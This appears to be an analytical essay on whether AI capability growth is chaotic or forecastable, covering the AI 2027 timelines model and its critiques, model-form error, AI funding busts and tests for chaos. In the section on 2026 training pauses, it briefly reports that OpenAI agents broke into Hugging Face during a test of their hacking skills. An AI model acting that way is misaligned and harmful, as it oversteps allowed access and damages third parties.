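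The returns exponent $q$ is more sensitive still. This table sets $k$ and $A_0$ to 1 in the growth law:

| Time | $q = 0.9$ | $q = 1$ | $q = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 14 | 20 | 35 |
| 6 | 110 | 400 | 9,500 |
| 9 | 610 | 8,100 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,000 | 22,000 | infinite |

At time 1, capability has almost tripled, and the other two curves are still within 6% of the exponential. By time 9, those two curves differ from each other by a factor of 16 million. Changing the exponent from 1 to 1.01 would raise the value at time 9 by about half. No estimate of the feedback from AI to AI research is nearly that precise. Tadepalli's interval for a closely related return, for example, runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

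Dates again vary less than levels. Capability reaches 8,100 at time 5.9 with the highest exponent, at 9 with the middle one and at 14.6 with the lowest. This range is still too wide for most planning, even though none of it comes from chaos.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with a model of when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. The group defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches a length the forecaster considers sufficient. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland chose ten years of work and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

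Lifland gave 45% of the probability to exponential growth, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. In the faster case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_0\big(1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big) = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

As $n$ increases, this total approaches $T_0/\alpha$, the time at which the horizon becomes infinite. That is ten times the first doubling time if $\alpha$ is 10%, and twenty times if $\alpha$ is 5%. It doesn't depend on the starting horizon.

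The model's central values were a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The next table gives the waiting times in months for several values of $\alpha$, before accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Each doubling shorter by | Month and a half of work | Ten years of work | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
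| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference moves the forecast date by more than two years if the doubling time never changes, but by less than eight months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The value of $\alpha$ matters more than the forecasters' disagreement about task length. This is the same sensitivity as the sensitivity to $q$, because shortening each doubling by 10% is equivalent to the growth law with an exponent of 1.15, and shortening it by 5% is equivalent to an exponent of 1.07.

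### A critique of the curve

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* by titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under that pseudonym. The original simulations varied many parameters at random but fixed $\alpha$ at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes. Failing to vary $\alpha$ was the much worse omission, because a different value could have moved the dates by years, while a mistake in the starting horizon would have moved them somewhat.

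Another complaint was that the horizon becomes infinite on the same date wherever it starts. A Reddit user had rerun the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 36 doublings lower. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder stayed at mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, argues that the doubling time depends on the level of capability rather than the date. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. Suppose the doubling time is five months at a 15-minute horizon and shrinks by 10% with each doubling. The doubling time at a one-millisecond horizon would then have been about 40 months, and an AI at that level would need 29 years to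 reach 15 minutes.

That answer is right if the AI really is less capable, but not if METR has mismeasured the tasks. If every task were 30% shorter than its label, the horizons would fall but the doubling times wouldn't change, so the date when the horizon becomes infinite shouldn't move.

The harder question is whether the doubling time should shrink at all, leaving aside any help that AI gives to research. The physicist titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier to add, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones. Near the end of the original curve, the horizon also goes from a thousand years of work to ten thousand in about five weeks, and titotal could see nothing in ordinary AI development that would cause such a jump.

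Lifland replied with two reasons for faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by METR's definition, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must reach infinity at some finite level of development. He also argued that long tasks mostly draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI with the skills for a 1,000-year project therefore needs little more for a 2,000-year project, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks takes a lot of separate specialist knowledge.

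These arguments support the shape of the curve much better than the 10% cut in each doubling time. If each doubling were only 1% shorter than the last, the horizon would still become infinite, but that would take 100 times as long as the first doubling, or about 37 years if the first took 4.5 months. Until then, the curve would be hard to tell from an exponential. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Lifland said that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is one of the method's biggest limitations. He also said that his belief that growth will eventually be faster than exponential hardly depends on past data.

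So he set the parameter largely by intuition. He estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve, and then fitted the formula to them. The formula sped up too early, at short horizons, but he kept it because he found no better one that was equally simple.

### How far the revisions moved the date

The critics also found a programming error. The model multiplied the speed of research by a factor that rose from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrived. At the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, giving a factor of 1.87. When run backwards to 2022, the faulty code gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down.

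Correcting this delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months, about as much as lowering $\alpha$ from 10% to 5% does in the table for Jurkovic's threshold. Lifland's median in the simpler model moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after all the corrections and improvements prompted by criticism from two readers, titotal and Peter Johnson. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

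Later versions measure progress in effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. Progress along the same curve therefore takes longer if investment in chips slows. The central estimate is now that each doubling requires 8% less than the one before, so the curve reaches infinity at 12.5 times the requirement for the first doubling, instead of ten times. Lifland also raised the weight on faster-than-exponential growth from 45% to 90%, but his revised models gave later dates overall, so more confidence in such growth evidently doesn't have to mean an earlier forecast.

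The more complex version of the model started with an estimate of when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The forecasters estimated the best human's score at 1.5. They fitted an S-curve to past scores with its ceiling fixed at 2.0, and reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 gave similar dates. But all of these ceilings are above 1.5, and a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach that score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve showed AI already near its maximum. Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo reasonably rejected that fit, because known solutions already scored twice as high as its ceiling. The simulations used the forecasters' own estimates of the date, so the S-curve influenced the results only indirectly.

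In titotal's view, nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* counters that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who decides to go to law school without thinking about AI, for example, implicitly assumes it won't transform legal work soon. That is a good reason to publish a rough model, but not to treat the 55% or the 30% as a measured probability, since correcting and improving the code was enough to change one into the other.

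### An error in the form of the model

Better estimates of $\alpha$ wouldn't help if the curve were wrong. To show this, titotal fitted two curves with three constants each to METR's data. One was the AI 2027 curve, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, and the other accelerated more gently. Both fit the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

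Another chart showed six curves, each with a plausible story, that put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never. The two fastest curves reached Jurkovic's threshold, 80% success on tasks that take a month and a half of work (about 250 hours), in mid-2026. Both forecasts have since failed. The 50% horizon METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview that spring had an upper bound of 55 hours, and the horizon at 80% success would be shorter.

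No choice of constants turns one of these curves into another, so choosing the wrong curve is a structural error. Such an error can ruin a forecast even when the system isn't chaotic. Suppose the true rule is $dA/dt = A(1 - A/1000)$ and a forecaster leaves out the $-A^2/1000$ term. Starting from $A = 1$, the omission changes the initial speed of growth by only a tenth of a percent, but the missing term grows with capability. At time 3 the forecast is 20.1 and the true value is 19.7. At time 9 the forecast is 8,100 and the true value is 890.

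A hyperbolic model must also fail at some point before capability becomes infinite. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it may still be accurate over a wide range of capability if the limit it leaves out is many orders of magnitude above the starting level, though growth would cross that range quickly. The forecaster has to know roughly at what level of capability that limit would start to dominate, which early data can't show.

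### The apprentice's casino

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that a perfect model of a chaotic system still gives good probabilities from an imprecise start, but even a slight error in the model's form can make the probabilities misleading. They call this sensitivity to model error the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

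Their example is a pond in which the number of fish, as a share of the maximum, is $x$. A Freshman Apprentice believes that $x$ follows the logistic map at $\mu = 4$. A Senior Apprentice knows the true rule, which differs slightly. With $u = x(1-x)$, the rules for the next value are

$$\text{Freshman: } 4u \qquad\qquad \text{truth: } 4u - 0.8\,\varepsilon\,u(1-4u)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the two never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. Neither apprentice knows the exact starting value, so each tracks 1,024 possible starting values and counts how many end up in each of 32 equal bins.

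After four steps, the Freshman's and Senior's probabilities are still similar. After eight steps in the main example, they hardly overlap, so the Freshman assigns almost no probability to what actually happens. Frigg and colleagues repeated the test from 2,048 random starting distributions. At step eight, the Freshman's probabilities agreed with the Senior's in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as badly wrong as in the main example.

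The Freshman then opens a casino and takes bets on which bin the number of fish will fall into four steps ahead, when his probabilities still look good. He sets the payout for each bin at one divided by the probability he gives it. Nine gamblers have £1,000 each and no special knowledge. The first always bets a tenth of his money on bins with a probability above a half, the second on bins between a quarter and a half, and so on down to the least likely bins. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times what they started with. In 2,048 repetitions where the casino starts with £1 million, most casinos fail within a few rounds and none lasts beyond about 40. The big losses come from events to which the model gave very low probabilities, because those carry the largest payouts.

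### How much of the argument holds

The experiment is sound, but it doesn't show that an arbitrarily small structural error does this much harm. Each step adds a new error of at most 0.005, which then doubles on average with each further step, so the total error grows about as fast as a starting error of similar size would. The table shows how each kind of error affects a run of the logistic map from 0.300: a start of 0.301, a growth parameter of 3.99 instead of 4, and the pond's true rule in place of the Freshman's.

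| Step | No error | Wrong start | Wrong parameter | Wrong form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.493 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.011 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.162 | 0.347 |

Each error changes the first step by 0.001 to 0.003. The difference from the correct run passes 0.1 at step 7 for the wrong start, step 6 for the wrong parameter and step 8 for the wrong form. The prediction-horizon formula works roughly for all three, if the error per step replaces the starting error for the wrong parameter and the wrong form. Making $\varepsilon$ a thousand times smaller would therefore let the Freshman forecast about ten steps further. At any fixed step, his forecast approaches the true one as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.

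The Freshman's cloud of starts was also probably too narrow for his model. An average error grows 256-fold over eight steps. The two clouds were still apart after that, inside a range of length 1, so they must have begun with a spread of about 0.002 or less, which is under half of the largest one-step error. His rule was too inaccurate to make use of such a precise estimate of the fish population. With an initial spread of 0.02, both clouds would have covered most of the range by step eight, and his forecast would have been vague rather than confidently wrong.

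Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to show that the pond isn't a special case. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its paths only slightly, after a small relabelling of the states. Mathematicians have proved that almost all smooth systems on two-dimensional surfaces are stable, but Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that this doesn't hold for smooth systems in general. Frigg and colleagues therefore conclude that modellers should have to prove their models stable before using them for predictions.

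Stability in this sense is the wrong test for a forecast, because it allows relabelling. The rule that doubles an angle and drops whole turns is structurally stable. Yet if the true rule also adds a tiny amount $\delta$ at each step, a forecast that uses the doubling rule from the correct start is wrong by $(2^n - 1)\delta$ after $n$ steps. Some path of the wrong model stays close to the true one, but it starts from a different angle, which the forecaster doesn't know. Conversely, an unstable system can still be predictable for as long as a forecaster needs. The paper itself describes the step from instability to bad probabilities as a plausibility argument with no rigorous proof.

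It also concedes that the mismatch may be temporary. By steps 16 and 32, the two apprentices' probabilities look alike again, because both have spread out towards similar long-run distributions. Frigg and colleagues warn that two similar rules don't necessarily have similar long-run distributions, and that a system whose conditions keep changing, such as the climate, has no long-run distribution. General statements are safer, such as that the fish population will stay between zero and its maximum.

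Error bars based on a spread of forecasts from slightly different starts cover only the uncertainty about the start. If the model's form is wrong, the true outcome can lie far outside them, and the output won't show it. Averaging over every possible model would fix this in principle, but Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can define the set of all possible models or decide how much weight each deserves. They tentatively suggest no longer treating the model's output as probabilities. When the Freshman set his payouts as if every event were at least 20% likely, none of the nine gamblers got rich, though his odds no longer corresponded to probabilities that add up to one.

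Weather forecasters deal with this more practically by including the model's own error in the spread of their forecasts. Palmer reports that since 1999 they have added random terms to their models to represent clouds and other processes too small for the models to capture. This widens the spread where the equations are least reliable.

A model that forecasts well can still give a wrong estimate of its own uncertainty. In 2023 the atmospheric scientists Tobias Selz and George Craig made the differences between pairs of starting conditions a thousand times smaller than usual and measured how quickly the forecasts separated. The small-scale differences grew rapidly in physics-based weather models but hardly grew in an AI model trained on past weather, even though such AI models forecast about as well as physics-based ones under ordinary conditions. A forecaster who relied on the AI model would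 have greatly overestimated how predictable the weather would be with near-perfect measurements.

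## Does AI progress meet the conditions for chaos?

The case that AI progress is chaotic needs four premises:

1. Present capability helps to determine future capability.
2. The process can overshoot and fall back.
3. Its parameters lie in the chaotic range.
4. Forecasters need the path itself, because an average wouldn't answer their question.

These premises are reconstructed from the mathematics of chaotic maps, not taken from one author's argument, and the worked examples that follow use assumed numbers. If any premise is false, forecasts of AI can still be wrong, but not because of chaos.

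The premise about feedback is easy to accept because AI already does part of the work of building better AI, though the loop is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. But feedback alone is little evidence of chaos. A quantity that grows by 50% a year also depends on its present level, and its path is smooth. Chips, money and researchers also shape later capability, so a forecaster who tracked only capability could mistake the effects of a regular investment cycle for random shocks.

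### Lost funding and lost capability

Capability, meaning what developers know how to build, rarely goes down. A trained model is a file that its developer can copy, and many people know how to train another. But funding and demand can fall quickly, and the AI winters are the usual evidence of this.

The evidence for an AI winter in the 1970s is mixed. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA, the research agency of the US military, spent $3 million a year for five years on a program to understand continuous speech. It dropped a planned five-year extension because some of its managers thought the systems had missed their targets, and it didn't fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. Yet DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell in those years. The historian Thomas Haigh denies that there was a winter at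 all, because membership of the main American interest group for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

The bust of the late 1980s is clearer. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) reports that companies invested roughly $1 billion in AI in 1985, mostly because of expert systems. US government funding, including DARPA's Strategic Computing Program, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. But expert systems failed on cases slightly outside their rules and were expensive to keep up to date. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) reports that DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987. Total federal funding was still rising the next year, so the cuts came after the disappointment. DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for its basic AI research, then fell from $35 million in 1991 to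 $22 million in 1996.

The technology kept improving through that bust. The National Research Council counted about 100 AI-related US patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996, though looser rules on patenting algorithms account for some of the increase. In 1990 Dragon Systems demonstrated software that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and by 1997 its product had a vocabulary of 23,000. Its founders had begun that work at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, under the speech program that DARPA later declined to renew.

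An AI capability can fall out of use even when people still know how to build it. By 1989 the computer maker DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. When those companies stopped maintaining their systems, they lost the capability in practice, although anyone could have rebuilt it. A developer today could cause a similar loss by withdrawing a model or restricting what it may do. Most forecasts of AI capability, though, concern what developers can build, and there is no good historical example of a large fall in that.

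### What a chart of records leaves out

Even if capability did fall, the usual charts wouldn't show it, because METR's trend line and charts of the leading ECI score follow only record-setting models, and a record can't go down. In the chaotic example with a ceiling of 100, the values were 50, 125, 31, 96, 108, 82 and 126. A chart of records would show only 50, 125 and 126, with a long gap before 126 and no fall to 31.

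A reversal in AI would therefore appear only as an unusually long wait for the next record, which can also have other causes. The time horizon grew by just over half a doubling in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then by 2.7 doublings in the next seven months. The slow stretch is poor evidence of a reversal, because investment was booming throughout and the later jump came with the first reasoning models.

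The number of records is evidence against one kind of chaos, in which capability fluctuates within a fixed range. If that were happening, new records would soon become rare. A hundred independent draws from the same distribution set about five records on average, whereas METR's original data contained 15 record-setting models. METR prefers to test strong models, which raises that count, but fluctuation within a fixed range can't explain a time horizon that grew from seconds to hours.

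### Chaos around a rising ceiling

Chaos could still exist around a trend. Suppose the ceiling in the discrete logistic map isn't fixed but grows by a factor $c$ at each step, perhaps because the supply of chips and data grows:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + gA_n\left(1-\frac{A_n}{K_n}\right), \qquad K_{n+1} = cK_n$$

Setting $x_n = gA_n/\big((1+g)K_n\big)$, which measures capability relative to its ceiling, gives the textbook logistic map again, now with

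$$\mu = \frac{1+g}{c}$$

If the ceiling triples every step and capability would grow 10.8-fold per step with nothing holding it back, then $\mu$ is 3.6, just inside the chaotic range. With $x$ starting at 0.5 and $A$ scaled to start at 1, the values of $A$ are 1, 5.4, 5.8, 43, 97, 420, 618 and 3,845. Capability rises at every step, sometimes by 8% and sometimes more than sevenfold, and the order of the spurts and stalls is chaotic. Only capability relative to the ceiling falls. The lack of any decline in AI capability therefore rules out the simplest version of chaos, but not chaos in general.

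Chaos begins when unrestrained growth per step is about 3.57 times the growth of the ceiling, so developers would have to far exceed what their chips and data can support in one step and make up for it in the next. A shortage would more likely slow them within the same step and so prevent the overshoot, since a company knows roughly how much computing power it will have before it plans a training run.

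### The spending boom

Investment is more likely to overshoot than capability is, because companies commit money to data centres before they know what customers will pay. Senator puts corporate AI investment in 2024 at more than $252 billion, about 250 times the 1985 figure without adjusting for inflation. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year, up 77% on 2025.

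Senator describes three ways for a boom to end. Disappointed investors may leave, as they did with expert systems. The boom may deflate slowly as people learn what the technology can do. Or the technology may justify the investment and transform the economy, as the internet eventually did. He finds mixed evidence, including one estimate that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail and another that 78% of organisations use AI for at least one function.

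How far spending could overshoot depends on how much it grows before bad news reaches the people who decide. The logistic equation with a delayed brake gives a rough guide:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI(t)\left(1-\frac{I(t-T)}{K}\right)$$

Here $I$ is investment, $K$ is the level that revenue can support and $T$ is the delay. If $kT$ is below $1/e$ (about 0.37), investment approaches $K$ smoothly. If $kT$ is between $1/e$ and $\pi/2$ (about 1.57), investment overshoots $K$ and then settles. If $kT$ is above $\pi/2$, investment cycles forever in a regular pattern.

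Growth of 77% a year corresponds to a $k$ of 0.57. If it takes two years to find out whether a new data centre pays, $kT$ is 1.14, and investment would overshoot and then settle. Permanent cycles would need a delay of about 2.75 years, or underlying growth faster than the observed 77%, which may already reflect some slowing. These numbers therefore make a bust quite plausible, but a chaotic series of busts would need an additional mechanism, such as the linked markets in which Roman and Bertolotti found irregular swings.

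After a bust, capability would probably grow more slowly for some years, but from the level it had already reached.

### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic may be another brake that acts late. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, without promising when it would resume.

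These events fit the pattern of delayed feedback because more capable systems caused incidents, which led developers to slow down. But only about five weeks passed between the attack and the announcement of the first pause. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows by only about 20% in five weeks, and $kT$ is 0.19. A response this quick wouldn't cause an overshoot in the delay equation. Slower responses, such as new laws, could matter more.

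The ECI had not departed from its trend by September 2026. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 thirteen months later, a gain of 17 points when the trend of 14 points a year predicted about 15. Forecasters can learn little about the pauses from Astra's score, because OpenAI already had the model in early August. The pauses may also have been too short to detect. A two-week halt in all progress would leave the index about half a point below its trend, and a six-month halt would leave it seven points below. Even from the longer halt, a forecaster could learn only that people had stopped, not whether a chaotic rule had made them stop.

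### How much data a test for chaos needs

Nobody has measured the parameters that determine whether AI progress is steady or chaotic. The alternative is to look for chaos directly in past data, usually by finding two similar states and comparing what followed each. A state here normally means several consecutive values, such as the scores of three successive leading models.

The mathematical physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle worked out in 1992 how many observations this takes. Suppose the system's states fill a region of dimension $D$, which is roughly the number of variables needed to describe its long-run behaviour. With $N$ states there are about $N^2/2$ pairs. The share of pairs that lie within a tenth of the full range of each other is about $0.1^D$. For the test to have even one close pair to work with, $N^2 \times 0.1^D$ must be at least about 1, so

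$$N \gtrsim 10^{D/2}$$

Under this limit, for example, 10,000 observations are enough to estimate dimensions up to 8 (*Estimating fractal dimensions*, 2021). The paper also reports a stricter rule from Tsonis and colleagues, which requires about $10^{2+0.4D}$ observations to estimate a dimension $D$ with 95% confidence.

Estimating a Lyapunov exponent takes more data than estimating a dimension. The exponent is an average over the whole range, so most states need a close neighbour, not just one pair somewhere in the record. $N \times 0.1^D$ must therefore be at least 1, which squares the number of observations required.

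| Dimension | Minimum to estimate the dimension | Minimum to estimate a Lyapunov exponent | Stricter rule for the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 250 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 630 |
| 3 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 320 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

METR's data on time horizons covered 26 AIs when Nguyen and Fithian analysed it. By the most generous column, 26 observations are barely enough to estimate a dimension of 2.8. They are enough to estimate a Lyapunov exponent only if the dimension is at most 1.4, whereas chaos in continuous time needs a dimension above 2. The stricter rule requires at least 100 observations, however low the dimension.

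Testing more models wouldn't help much. Testing ten models released in the same month would measure one state of the field more precisely, but it wouldn't add later states. If each generation lasts six months, collecting 100 successive states would take 50 years. Fields with annual records have the same problem. *Chaotic time series Part I* concludes that researchers need methods that use less data to establish chaos with certainty in climatology, epidemiology and economics.

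Noise can look like chaos here, as it can in patent counts, and can produce a large false Lyapunov exponent. Suppose that scores scatter around their trend purely by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher finds two models whose deviations from the trend differ by 0.1 points, then compares the deviations of the models that followed each of them. Those will differ by about 1.1 points on average, regardless of the gap between the first two. The gap appears to have grown elevenfold in one step, which would imply a Lyapunov exponent of 2.4, more than three times that of the logistic map at its most chaotic.

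With plenty of precise data, a researcher could distinguish chaos from pure noise. In a chaotic series, a smaller initial gap between two states takes longer to reach full size, while in pure noise every gap reaches full size at once. Seeing this requires many pairs of nearly equal states, measured precisely enough to show how far apart they are. METR's time horizon estimates for the newest models are much too uncertain for that.

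According to *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015), estimates of Lyapunov exponents often change greatly with the algorithm's settings, the length of the record and the noise. Representing each state with more successive values than the system has variables also produces spurious exponents, which researchers often can't tell from the real ones. A published exponent for AI progress would therefore deserve little weight at present, whether positive or negative.

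Fitting a specific mechanism takes fewer observations. Robert May did this to place insect populations in the steady or chaotic regime. For AI, it would mean measuring how strongly growth slows when chips, data or money run short, and how long the slowdown takes to begin. The answer would depend on choosing the right mechanism.

### A trend with oscillations that speed up

Irregular progress could also follow a pattern that isn't chaotic. Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, suggests testing a formula that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles. Applied to the time horizon $h$, its standard form is

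$$\ln h(t) = a + (t_c-t)^m\Big[b_1 + b_2\cos\big(\omega\ln(t_c-t)+\varphi\big)\Big]$$

The formula has seven parameters. The critical date $t_c$ is when the present kind of growth ends, and $m$ sets how growth changes on the way there. Growth is faster than exponential if $b_1$ is negative and $m$ is between 0 and 1. The formula reduces to METR's exponential if $m$ is 1 and there is no oscillation. $b_1$ sets the size of the trend, $b_2$ sets the size of the oscillation, $\omega$ sets its frequency, and $\varphi$ sets where in the cycle it starts. $a$ is the logarithm of the horizon at the critical date.

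The oscillations get shorter as $t_c$ approaches. Sornette usually finds $\omega$ between 6 and 8 in financial bubbles, so each cycle is 2.2 to 2.9 times shorter than the one before. Runchey offers a possible mechanism for AI. A few laboratories watch one another and alternate between racing to release models and pausing for safety reviews, training and fundraising. Growing competition could shorten each round.

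He likes the formula because it can be proved wrong. The critical date may pass without a change, $m$ may fall outside 0 to 1, or the oscillations may be missing. He promises to drop the hypothesis for time horizons if a competent fit finds either of the last two. His complaint that METR's exponential has no such conditions is too harsh. An exponential with error bars also gives predictions that can turn out wrong, and Ajeya Cotra judged her own forecast too low within weeks.

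When $m$ is between 0 and 1, the formula in this form makes the growth rate infinite at the critical date $t_c$, but the horizon itself reaches the finite value $e^a$. The horizon would become infinite only if $m$ were negative. The formula therefore doesn't imply Runchey's further claim that the horizon stops being a finite, meaningful number at the critical date.

He doesn't fit the formula because he considers METR's series too short to estimate seven parameters with confidence intervals. A rough calculation supports him. If $\omega$ is 7 and the critical date $t_c$ is the start of 2029, the formula goes through fewer than two full oscillations between 2019 and the end of 2026. Almost any slow period followed by a fast one could match that. If a longer record confirmed the pattern, it would be evidence against chaos, because anyone who knew the seven parameters could predict each speedup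 and slowdown up to $t_c$.

### Predicting the path or the average

If AI progress were chaotic, though evidence for this is missing, even a superintelligence could forecast it only a little further ahead than people can, as in the pinball example. Heninger and Johnson (2023) generalize this argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Instruments have finite precision, calculations have rounding errors and no system is fully isolated, so some uncertainty always remains, and chaos amplifies it.

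AI Impacts applies the argument from chaos to weather and human brains, not to the growth of AI capability, but parts of it could carry over. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers it likely that markets are chaotic to some extent, and argues that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle because small differences in neural activity can grow within a second. If so, nobody could predict which researcher will have an important idea on a given day.

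One reply is that the argument would also rule out plans that succeed. People already plan in a world full of chaotic systems, by relying on the regularities that remain or by intervening. AI Impacts accepts a version of this: people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds if they keep adjusting to the growing uncertainty. Companies have much more control over a training schedule than anyone has over the weather.

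Heninger and Johnson grant that the statistics of a simple chaotic system remain predictable. Whether those statistics are enough for forecasting AI depends on the question. A forecast meant to inform next year's budget or law needs an approximate date or capability level, so its usefulness depends on how far a chaotic path can stray from its average.

In the example with the tripling ceiling, capability stays between 0.32 and 0.90 of the ceiling in the long run, so two paths under the same ceiling never differ by more than a factor of 2.8. If each step takes six months, the average doubling time is just under four months, and the worst error in a forecast date is about half a year. No amount of measurement would remove that error, but it wouldn't grow over ten or twenty years.

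Errors do grow if the chaos affects the rate of progress and nothing pulls capability back to a trend. Suppose the horizon grows by $2.8x_n$ doublings every six months, where $x_n$ follows the logistic map at $\mu = 4$, as it might if funding swung chaotically between nothing and twice its average. The mean is 2.8 doublings a year. Successive values of this map are uncorrelated, like white noise, so deviations from the mean add up as they do in a random walk. The typical error is 1.4 doublings after one year and 2.8 after four, or about a year's progress. The shocks estimated from the actual record were 0.87 doublings in one year. If the average rate stays the same, even this extreme case of chaos would make long forecasts only moderately worse than the estimated shocks already make them.

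That condition may not hold. Heninger and Johnson note that a chaotic system's statistics can themselves change unpredictably, and that some systems have several possible long-run behaviours, with the starting conditions determining which one occurs. In these cases, historical averages are no more reliable than a detailed forecast. AI progress could have this problem if a funding bust determined whether research feedback became strong enough to sustain growth on its own. A small difference in the bust's timing would then determine whether progress hit a long plateau or exploded, and averaging the two outcomes wouldn't give a useful forecast.
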